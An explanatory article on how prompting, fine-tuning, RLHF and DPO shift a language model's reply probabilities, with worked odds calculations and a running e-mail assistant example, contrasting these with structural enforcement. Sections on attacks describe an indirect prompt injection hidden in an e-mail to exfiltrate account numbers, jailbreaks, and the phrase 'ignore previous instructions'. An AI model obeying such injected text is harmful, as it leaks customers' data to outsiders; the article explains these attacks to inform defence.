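# RLHF, fine-tuning and prompt engineering compared: how they shape language model behaviour and why their guarantees are statistical

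## What are prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF, and how does structural enforcement differ?

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a language model with ordinary software around it. Developers use three main methods to shape the model's behaviour. Prompt engineering changes the text the model reads. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards replies that people prefer. All three make some replies more likely and others less likely. Structural enforcement instead uses code around the model to make a defined output or action impossible, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

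### How a language model writes

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Thank you for your", the token "patience" might get 15 per cent and "trombone" almost nothing. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities (engineers call this sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a text x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

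p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The term "language model distribution" covers both the probabilities of the next token and the probabilities of whole replies that follow from them.

Developers can control how random the sampling is with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 99 and 1 per cent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75 and 25. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so that, as *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) puts it, the same prompt always produces the same response. In practice, small numerical differences between runs can still change the output. Temperature zero also doesn't ensure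 good replies, because the model may give the same bad reply to a prompt every time, and a slightly different prompt may make a different token the most likely.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, score its prediction of each next token, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has had no training in how to behave. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions as on an exam paper, or reply "that's a stupid question", because people write all of these things.

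### Three ways to change what it writes

Suppose a company connects a language model to its mailbox and its customer database. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up the customer, drafts a reply and can send it. A model that has such tools and chooses its own sequence of steps is called an agent. The company's one firm rule is that an employee must approve any e-mail containing customer data before it is sent.

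Prompt engineering is the easiest method to apply. The developer writes the rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, and may add a few examples of correct behaviour. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use nearly this rule as an example in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, and say that an agent with such an instruction is statistically less likely to break it. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can use this method, including ordinary users, and the effect lasts as long as the text remains there. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. It only shapes the probabilities from which the program samples the reply, and nothing then checks the output.

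Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects pairs of inputs and replies, such as several hundred customer e-mails, each with a reply in which the assistant prepares a draft and asks for approval before sending it. Further training on these pairs makes such replies more likely, with or without a reminder in the prompt. The training takes place before the model goes into use and requires access to the weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. The option is narrowing for closed models. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would wind down self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost the ability to start new jobs on July 2, 2026, and active customers will lose it on January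 6, 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model.

RLHF also changes the weights, but it learns from comparisons instead of example answers. People see two replies to the same input and choose the better one. In the running case, one reply sends the customer's account details straight away and the other asks an employee first, and the raters choose the second. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score that stands in for human judgement. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this makes preferred answers more probable and the others less so, and adds that good preference data can be expensive and slow to collect at scale. That is one reason why RLHF is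 mostly done by the companies that build the models. A firm that deploys an e-mail assistant usually inherits its supplier's RLHF, including the preferences of the supplier's raters.

RLHF is itself a kind of fine-tuning. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), for example, describes it as a process in which developers fine-tune a base model to maximise a learned reward. From here on, "fine-tuning" on its own means supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF.

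Commercial products usually combine fine-tuning, RLHF and prompting, in that order. The standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows, is to fine-tune the model on instructions, train a reward model and then apply reinforcement learning. These steps now belong to a wider family of "post-training" techniques. The system prompt, which is added afterwards, depends on this earlier training. A base model may treat "never send customer data without approval" as the opening of a document to continue, and training on instructions makes it likely to act on the sentence instead.

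### What attackers try to do

No matter how well the developer does all this, the assistant still has a working send function and some probability of using it wrongly, and some people will deliberately try to raise that probability.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies it as an attack by the system's main user, the person typing the request. A *universal* jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain.

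With prompt injection the user is normally the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an e-mail, and the model follows them. Microsoft (2025) mentions white text on a white background as one way of hiding them from the human reader. In the running case a stranger writes to the company, and somewhere below the signature the message tells the assistant to search the mailbox for account numbers and forward them to an outside address. No employee has asked for anything improper. (Security writers often call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the bare term for a wider class, which includes attacks that the user types in directly.)

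The model has this weakness because it receives the company's rule, the employee's request and the stranger's e-mail as one run of tokens, and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older problem in databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and insecure websites executed them. Programmers solved this with queries that keep commands and data in separate channels, so that the database can never run a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no such channels, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix.

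Researchers measure both kinds of attack with the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged successful. The judge may be a human, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. The rate also depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, on settings such as the system prompt and the temperature, and on how the testers count repeated attempts. If an attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, an attacker who may try twenty times will get through in about 64 per cent of cases. Testers could therefore report an attack success rate of either 5 or 64 per cent for the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a rate of 65 per cent for one attack and 40 per cent for another does not by itself show that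 the first attack is better.

### Structural enforcement and learned filters

A language model only writes text, so it cannot send an e-mail itself. Some of that text may be a request in an agreed format, such as a line naming a "send" function, a recipient and a message. Ordinary software reads the line, looks up the function and contacts the mail server with the assistant's credentials. Structural enforcement acts in these later steps. If the credentials only allow reading, the server rejects the request. No e-mail is sent, whether the model writes the request once in a thousand runs or a successful prompt injection makes it write one every time.

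*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of the main risks in language model applications, describes almost the same situation. A personal assistant needs to read a mailbox to summarise it, but the plugin its developer chose can also send e-mail. A malicious e-mail gets the assistant to look for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers three remedies: using a plugin that has no send function, logging in to the mail service with read-only permission, or letting the assistant write drafts while the user presses "send". Microsoft says Copilot in Outlook works in the third way. OWASP lists a limit on the number of e-mails per hour separately because it would only reduce the damage.

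The first two remedies stop the assistant from sending anything at all, including the harmless replies that the company may have wanted it for. The third comes closest to the original rule, but the code guarantees only that a person clicked, not that the person read the draft. Kaptein and colleagues raise this concern about human approval in general, warning that a reviewer with too much context and too little time may approve things without checking them.

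A developer can constrain text in a similar way by having the program that samples tokens discard any that would break a required format before it chooses one. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that such methods can guarantee correct syntax but not correct meaning. For example, an e-mail assistant constrained this way could enter only approved addresses in the recipient field, but the message it writes could still be wrong.

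A hard guarantee consists of a defined event that cannot occur and the assumptions that must hold, such as that the mail server checks permissions and that the assistant has no other way to reach the outside world. Defining the right event matters as much as writing the code. Suppose the company tries to prevent attacks by blocking every incoming e-mail that contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". No e-mail with those words will ever reach the model, but an attack worded differently still can. David C warns against relying on such lists, since an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase.

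Learned filters are meant to close that gap. A learned filter is a separate trained classifier that screens what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. The company in the running case could put a classifier on outgoing mail to stop any message that appears to contain customer data. Like structural enforcement, such a filter stands outside the main model, so manipulating the assistant does not automatically defeat the filter. Ordinary code can then block every message the filter flags. But the decision to flag a message is a statistical judgement based on training data. Ramnauth and colleagues note that classifiers of this kind depend on fixed categories and finite sets of labelled examples, so they miss subtler harms and sometimes block innocent text. If the company's filter misses a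 message containing customer data, the message still goes out. Learned filters therefore fall between the two groups.

### The contrast as its proponents put it

Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, make this distinction most clearly. They ask how each safeguard changes the set of paths an agent could take, where a path is the full sequence of steps in a task. An instruction in the prompt makes acceptable paths more likely, while taking away the e-mail permission removes every path in which the agent sends an e-mail. They call the second "genuine enforcement" and write of the first, "Prompting makes costly paths less likely; it does not remove them." The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list a company, Kyvvu B.V., among their affiliations. The lack of experiments matters little here, because the claim is about how the system is built,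 and no component checks the assistant's action against the instruction in the prompt. Measurement is still needed to find out how often the instruction fails.

The same paper also identifies a weakness in permissions, which apply regardless of what the assistant has already done. An assistant allowed to read the database and send e-mail can leak customer data, and ordinary access control cannot distinguish this harmful combination of actions from a useful one. The paper therefore proposes runtime policy engines, which check each proposed action against the steps that came before it. It also recommends keeping prompts, because they reduce the number of attempted violations.

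Ramnauth and colleagues (May 2026) extend the argument from prompts to training. They call the guarantees of RLHF and related methods "fundamentally statistical rather than formal". Training data can cover only a small sample of the conversations a model may have, and the people who rate replies bring their own assumptions. At best, training supports a statistical guarantee, which is a claim that failures stay below some rate, with a stated confidence, on a stated range of inputs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which aims to improve RLHF, calls the method highly effective at making models helpful but says that it does not fully prevent unsafe responses.

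Microsoft classes system prompts and Prompt Shields as "probabilistic" defences. It prefers "deterministic" defences because they give "hard guarantees", but concedes that they are not always available. For instance, nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically. Microsoft says some attacks get through because of randomness in the language model, such as in the sampling step. That seems to be only part of the explanation. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness from sampling, but the model could still follow an injected instruction that no tester had thought of.

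Safeguards with weaker guarantees are still useful because they can cover more behaviour, a trade-off that Ramnauth and colleagues describe. Training the e-mail assistant to be careful with customer information will have some effect on e-mails, chat replies and summaries, including cases nobody listed, such as a message that describes a customer's illness without giving a name. Withholding permission to send e-mail affects only that action, but blocks it every time. Code can enforce a rule only if someone can state it as a condition that a program can check, such as "no send request from this account". Two of Ramnauth and colleagues' examples, "be empathetic" and "do not escalate conflict", cannot be stated that way, at least so far. Their own system for therapy and school settings uses a second model to judge the first one's proposed replies before they go out, and they say it offers no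 absolute formal guarantee.

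## What does each method do to the model's probabilities?

Suppose the company's e-mail assistant runs on a base model, and a customer asks for the details of an account. In 30 per cent of runs the model sends the details straight away, which is the harmful reply here. In the other 70 per cent it asks an employee first. All the figures in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, so they don't show which method works best.

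Each method's effect is easier to describe with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The harmful reply has odds of 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so 0.43/1.43 is 0.30. Prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF each multiply the odds of the harmful reply by some factor. The factor can be tiny, but in practice it never reaches zero because of the way a language model computes probabilities.

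### Scores and the softmax function

At each step the last layer of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a vocabulary of V tokens with scores s₁ to s_V:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_V)]

Here exp(s) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. For any finite score the result is greater than zero, however negative the score. A token that scores 20 below a rival gets about one 485-millionth of the rival's probability, which is still more than nothing. Since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, every possible reply has some probability too. Only a score of minus infinity would give exactly zero. (A computer may round a minute probability down to zero, but it does this to any token with a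 low enough score, whatever the token means.)

Pre-training also leads the model to leave a little probability on unlikely words, as Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. When a token appears in the training text, the model incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Developers often train on each text only once, so every step brings unfamiliar text, and a model that gave unlikely words almost no probability would incur a large loss whenever one appeared. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one that gives every word a small share, which they call an idealised assumption.

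### Prompting: the same function with more input

Without an instruction, the model computes p(y | x), the probability of a reply y given the customer's e-mail x. When the developer adds a system prompt s, the model computes p(y | s, x). Statisticians call this conditioning. The prompt changes the model's input but not the function that maps text to probabilities.

Suppose the instruction to get an employee's approval cuts the odds of the harmful reply tenfold, from 0.43 to 0.043, so that its probability falls from 30 to 4.1 per cent. The factor of ten is specific to this instruction combined with this e-mail. With another e-mail, the model computes its scores from different text, and the same instruction might cut the odds by a factor of three or a thousand.

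Nobody can tell from a prompt's wording by what factor it will change the model's probabilities, so developers look for good prompts by trial and error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes how two of the researchers competed, each spending an hour looking for the opening text that would best get the base model GPT-3 to follow instructions. They chose the winner by the scores a reward model gave to the replies.

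### Supervised fine-tuning: copying the examples

Fine-tuning changes the function itself. The developer supplies an input x and an example reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) gives as the standard one:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use in pre-training. If the model gives an example token a probability of 0.7, the token adds 0.36 to the loss, and at 0.99 it adds 0.01. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly one, which softmax cannot produce from finite scores.

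The company's examples show an assistant that asks for approval. They never show the harmful reply, and the loss has no term for it, so it becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a single token determines whether the assistant asks or sends. Each training step raises the score of the "ask" token and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The less likely the harmful option becomes, the less each step lowers its score. When its probability has fallen from 30 per cent to 0.29 per cent, each step lowers its score by about a hundredth as much as at the start.

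The figure of 0.29 per cent comes from assuming that training widens the gap between the two log probabilities by 5, which multiplies the odds by exp(−5), or about 1/148.

Training with cross-entropy also teaches the model to reproduce mistakes in the data. If the assistant sends the details without asking in 1% of the company's examples for this kind of e-mail, the loss is lowest when the model does so 1% of the time. Loss is also an imperfect measure of how good an assistant is. OpenAI's researchers trained a model for 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts with replies from hired writers. The loss on examples outside the training set stopped improving after one pass, but further passes still improved the human ratings.

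### RLHF: turning comparisons into scores

RLHF starts from choices between two replies, and it needs a way to turn these into numbers. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score r, the reward, and that people prefer reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

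The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that raters will choose each reply half the time. In the e-mail example the difference is 2, so it predicts that they will choose the reply that asks for approval 88 per cent of the time. Developers train the reward model on pairs of replies that people have judged, minimising −log of the probability that the formula gives to the choice people made.

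For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Raters agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained with each group of raters left out in turn predicted the missing group's choices with just under 70 per cent accuracy. A reward therefore estimates the average preference of people who often disagree.

Because rewards are relative, no particular value means "safe". *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes the same problem in models of harmfulness trained on comparisons. If raters compare two harmless replies, one must be ranked as more harmful, and with as few as five replies this can cause the model to classify a harmless one as "unsafe". The paper instead uses labels of "safe" or "unsafe" for single replies, but its safety constraint still applies to the average over replies, not to each one.

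### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

Developers then adjust the language model, which they call the policy and write as π, to earn high rewards. They rarely maximise the reward alone. The usual objective is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is normally a copy of the model from just before RLHF. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

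KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out the steps, which need little more than the rules for logarithms. For one prompt, the objective is

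J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

The term in square brackets doesn't add up to one over all replies, so divide it by its total, Z. This gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

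Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, so training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. At the optimum, each reply's probability is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same result by calculus and calls the effect "exponentially tilting" the base policy.

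Z cancels when two replies are compared, so their odds change by a simple factor. With a reward gap of 2 and a β of 0.5, the odds of the harmful reply are multiplied by exp(−2/0.5), or about 1/55. If the reference is the base model, which gives the harmful reply a probability of 30 per cent, that probability falls to 0.78 per cent. Halving β squares the factor, so with β at 0.25 it is exp(−8), or about 1/2,981, and the probability falls to 0.014 per cent.

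The best possible policy still gives a low-reward reply a probability of 0.78 per cent, because removing it would raise the penalty more than the average reward. The KL divergence would rise only from 0.318 to 0.357, but with β at 0.5 that would add 0.019 to the penalty and removing the reply would add only 0.016 to the average reward. More generally, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, the optimum does too. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this kind of training "support-preserving", because the set of possible outputs stays the same while their probabilities change.

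A developer could make the harmful reply rarer by lowering β further, but that would also increase the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful reply 1 above the acceptable one. The optimum then produces the harmful reply 76 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, and 96 per cent of the time with β at 0.25.

With no penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. In theory, the harmful reply would then have a probability of zero, but so would every acceptable reply except one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that this discards the preferences of minorities among the raters.

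### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescaling. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, so that RLHF approximates the updated distribution. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the original model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. On this view, prompting and RLHF both condition the original distribution, but a prompt does so only while its text is present, whereas RLHF builds an approximation of the conditioned distribution into the weights.

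Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty matters. Maximising reward alone favours one best action, whereas a language model should produce a variety of good text. Even with a perfect reward, an unpenalised model would repeat its single best reply. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem, and cite related methods that work well without it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same cause of the collapse, but keeps reinforcement learning and changes the objective, dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability. The algebra behind the Bayesian reading is not in dispute, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps. But the Bayesian reading explains less about what happens during training. Korbak and colleagues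 admit, for example, that it doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence over a training run, or help much in choosing settings such as β.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. If π* follows from the reward, the reward also follows from π*:

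r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z would be very hard to compute, because it adds up all possible replies. But the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z drops out. What is left is a loss that contains only the language model and the reference. With y_w for the reply people preferred, y_l for the one they rejected, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

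loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The developer needs a file of comparisons but no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new replies during training.

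In the e-mail example, 88 per cent of raters prefer the reply that asks for approval, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. With β at 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds between the two replies have moved by 4, because 0.5 × 4 is 2. The harmful reply then has a probability of 0.78 per cent, the same as in RLHF.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm). When GPT-4 judged summaries of forum posts, it preferred DPO's to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. However, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that DPO can only learn from preference data, while other methods accept any reward, such as the result of a program that checks a mathematical answer.

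How well DPO matches RLHF depends on the comparisons. If raters always reject the harmful reply, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the DPO optimum then gives the rejected reply a probability of exactly zero, whatever the value of β. This is an exception to the rule that the optimum keeps every reply possible, because that rule assumes finite rewards. A softmax model with finite weights can approach zero but never reach it. The zero would also apply only to that exact text, so a reworded version that no rater saw could keep its probability.

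Comparisons also give no information about replies outside the pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO controls the ratio between two replies' probabilities but does not keep each probability close to the reference. Both can fall together, and the lost probability must then go to other replies. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs such a case for IPO, a close relative of DPO. The comparisons cover two of three possible replies, and even when the model fits them perfectly, its KL divergence from the reference has no upper limit.

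### How real training departs from the formula

The values of β in the e-mail example are large compared with those used in actual RLHF. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of early work on summaries, uses 0.05. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports 0.001. With a reward gap of 2 and a β of 0.05, the formula would leave the harmful reply about two chances in a billion billion. In practice, training ends long before it reaches this optimum, which is probably why most unwanted replies remain possible, rather than because of the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

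One obstacle is that PPO learns from replies the model itself writes. At a probability of 0.014 per cent, the harmful reply turns up about once in 7,000 attempts at this e-mail. Most updates therefore contain no direct evidence about it, and that evidence becomes scarcer as the reply becomes rarer.

The derivation also assumes that the model can produce any distribution, but a real model can produce only those its weights allow. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the consequences on very small models that choose each token by looking only at the one before, and that could not produce the ideal distribution. With a weak KL penalty, training made each of eight random base models produce almost only valid outputs, but with nearly all variety lost. Other models of the same kind came much closer to the ideal distribution, although one of them produced valid outputs only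 43 per cent of the time. The setting is artificial, but the mechanism doesn't depend on its details. If a model can't match the target distribution, the objective favours a narrow set of high-reward outputs.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar pattern when language models are trained for longer on reasoning. Under ordinary penalties, the model concentrated on some lines of reasoning and dropped others that would have carried over to new problems. When β was raised to 1.0, the penalty held back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

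Rewards also contain errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable checker using equations for the share of bad outputs. Without a KL penalty, that share goes to zero or one, depending on how good the checker is. With any positive β, it settles in between, but if the checker is poor, it can settle very close to one as β shrinks. Like the closed-form optimum, this result is about idealised equations and shows that the penalty limits the damage from bad rewards but leaves some bad outputs.

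Developers also change the objective. Most InstructGPT models received an additional reward for predicting ordinary pre-training text, because RLHF alone made models worse at some standard language tasks. The simple formula does not give the optimum of this combined objective.

Finally, the proof covers only prompts in the training distribution. For any other prompt, the model's behaviour depends on how the changes in its weights carry over, which the mathematics of the objective does not determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that controlling the KL divergence does not guarantee safety when the inputs change, and attackers try to cause such a change.

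### Feedback from AI systems and written rules

Developers now get much of the training signal from other models instead of human raters. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form in which people write a rubric and a language model uses it to judge pairs of replies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then chooses between pairs of replies by the same principles, and developers train the reward model on those choices.

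OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses written rules more directly. Developers first fine-tune a reasoning model on examples of reasoning through the relevant parts of a safety policy before answering. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that is given the policy.

These methods can make the signal more consistent, and they let developers state what they want in words. They still use the calculations described above, cross-entropy on examples followed by training towards a reward. A written rule affects which replies score highly during training. As with a rule in the system prompt, no program checks the assistant's replies against it afterwards.

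The same is true if the reward comes from ordinary code. The company could write a program that checks whether the assistant has sent data without approval, and subtract points during training whenever it has. Even if the check were perfectly accurate, the trained model would still have some probability of sending data without approval. To rule that out, the company has to run the check while the assistant is in use.

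### What sampling rules and masks change

The program that picks tokens can set probabilities to zero, and most programs do. In truncated sampling, the program selects a set of allowed tokens at each step, gives all others a probability of zero and rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to add up to one. Top-k sampling allows the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Developers introduced these rules to improve the writing, because the unlikely tokens include a lot of nonsense. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows that a model's probability estimates always contain some error.

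Hewitt and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96 per cent after the word "Donald". Top-p sampling with p at 0.95 then removes every other word in the vocabulary, including plausible ones such as "Duck".

Suppose again that a single token decides between asking and sending. With p at 0.95, the base model's harmful reply remains possible, because the acceptable one has only 70 per cent. After the system prompt, the acceptable reply has 95.9 per cent, so the program removes the harmful one and its probability is zero. But this zero depends on the input. If another customer's wording raises the harmful reply from 4.1 to 6 per cent, the program allows it again. Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) works in the same way with a threshold of 50 per cent, so it never picks the harmful token at 30 per cent and always picks it at 51 per cent.

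Truncation and greedy decoding are therefore code outside the model, but what they remove depends on the model's own probabilities. With a mask, the developer chooses what to remove. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target distribution gives zero probability to every text that contains a curse word and keeps the original relative probabilities of all other texts. Training a model towards this target gives an approximation. A program can meet the target exactly by checking each finished text, discarding any that contains a listed word and drawing another.

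For the e-mail assistant, the program could block the tokens that name the "send" function until an employee approves. The table compares this with the other methods, each starting from the same base model.

| Change to the base model (invented figures) | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% |
| System prompt | 1/10 | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | exp(−5), about 1/148 | 0.29% |
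| RLHF, reward gap 2, β = 0.5 | exp(−4), about 1/55 | 0.78% |
| RLHF, reward gap 2, β = 0.25 | exp(−8), about 1/2,981 | 0.014% |
| Mask on the "send" request | 0 | 0 |

A company would normally combine the methods. If their factors stayed the same when combined, fine-tuning, RLHF with β at 0.5 and the system prompt would together reduce the probability of the harmful reply to about 1 in 190,000. There is no reason to expect this, since a model that already asks for approval almost every time may respond differently to the instruction. The mask keeps the probability of the "send" request at zero whatever the other factors are.

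## How do the three methods compare in ordinary use?

Researchers test which method works best in practice by applying several to the same model and comparing the replies. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, fine-tuning and RLHF clearly beat prompting, but in a 2025 experiment prompting beat fine-tuning. Much of the difference is probably due to the models, because those of 2025 had already learned to follow instructions.

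### The early experiments

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains the best-known comparison. OpenAI's researchers tested four versions of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. One received customers' requests unchanged, and another received them after a prompt containing examples. The researchers trained the third by supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth by supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. They used no data from the test customers in training, and about 40 contractors judged the replies.

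The raters liked the RLHF version most, followed by the fine-tuned version, the prompted version and plain GPT-3. They preferred RLHF to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71 per cent, with margins of error of 3 and 4 points. They also preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to plain GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should only use information from the input, the share of replies with made-up information fell from 41 to 21 per cent with RLHF.

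The experiment shows that RLHF improved a model that had already been fine-tuned. It doesn't show that RLHF beats fine-tuning for the same effort, because the RLHF stage added training on rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts, whereas fine-tuning had used 13,000 prompts. A separate group of raters who had supplied no training data ranked the models in much the same way, which suggests that the original raters weren't just favouring a model trained on their own preferences.

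The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the version fine-tuned on 13,000 prompts. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while 57 per cent of requests from OpenAI's customers were for brainstorming and open-ended writing.

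A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had studied what happens when developers move a prompt into a model's weights. Their prompt consisted of 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A developer could try to make such a prompt permanent by fine-tuning the model on its text, but this has a different effect from prompting. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. Fine-tuning the model on the same list raises the probability it gives to similar texts, but doesn't make it likely to start the next text with 64.

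Askell and colleagues therefore used a method they call context distillation. They trained a copy of the model, without the prompt, to match the probabilities that the original model gave with the prompt. The copy then behaves roughly as if the prompt were there, but without the space and computing time a long prompt needs in every conversation. Raters preferred the model with the actual prompt about 53 per cent of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that the copy had lost something. The prompted model and the copy reduced toxic language by similar amounts. The researchers also found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when there are very few examples to learn from.

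The prompt made small models worse at writing code, apparently by confusing them, but made the models with 13 and 52 billion weights better at it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on newer models

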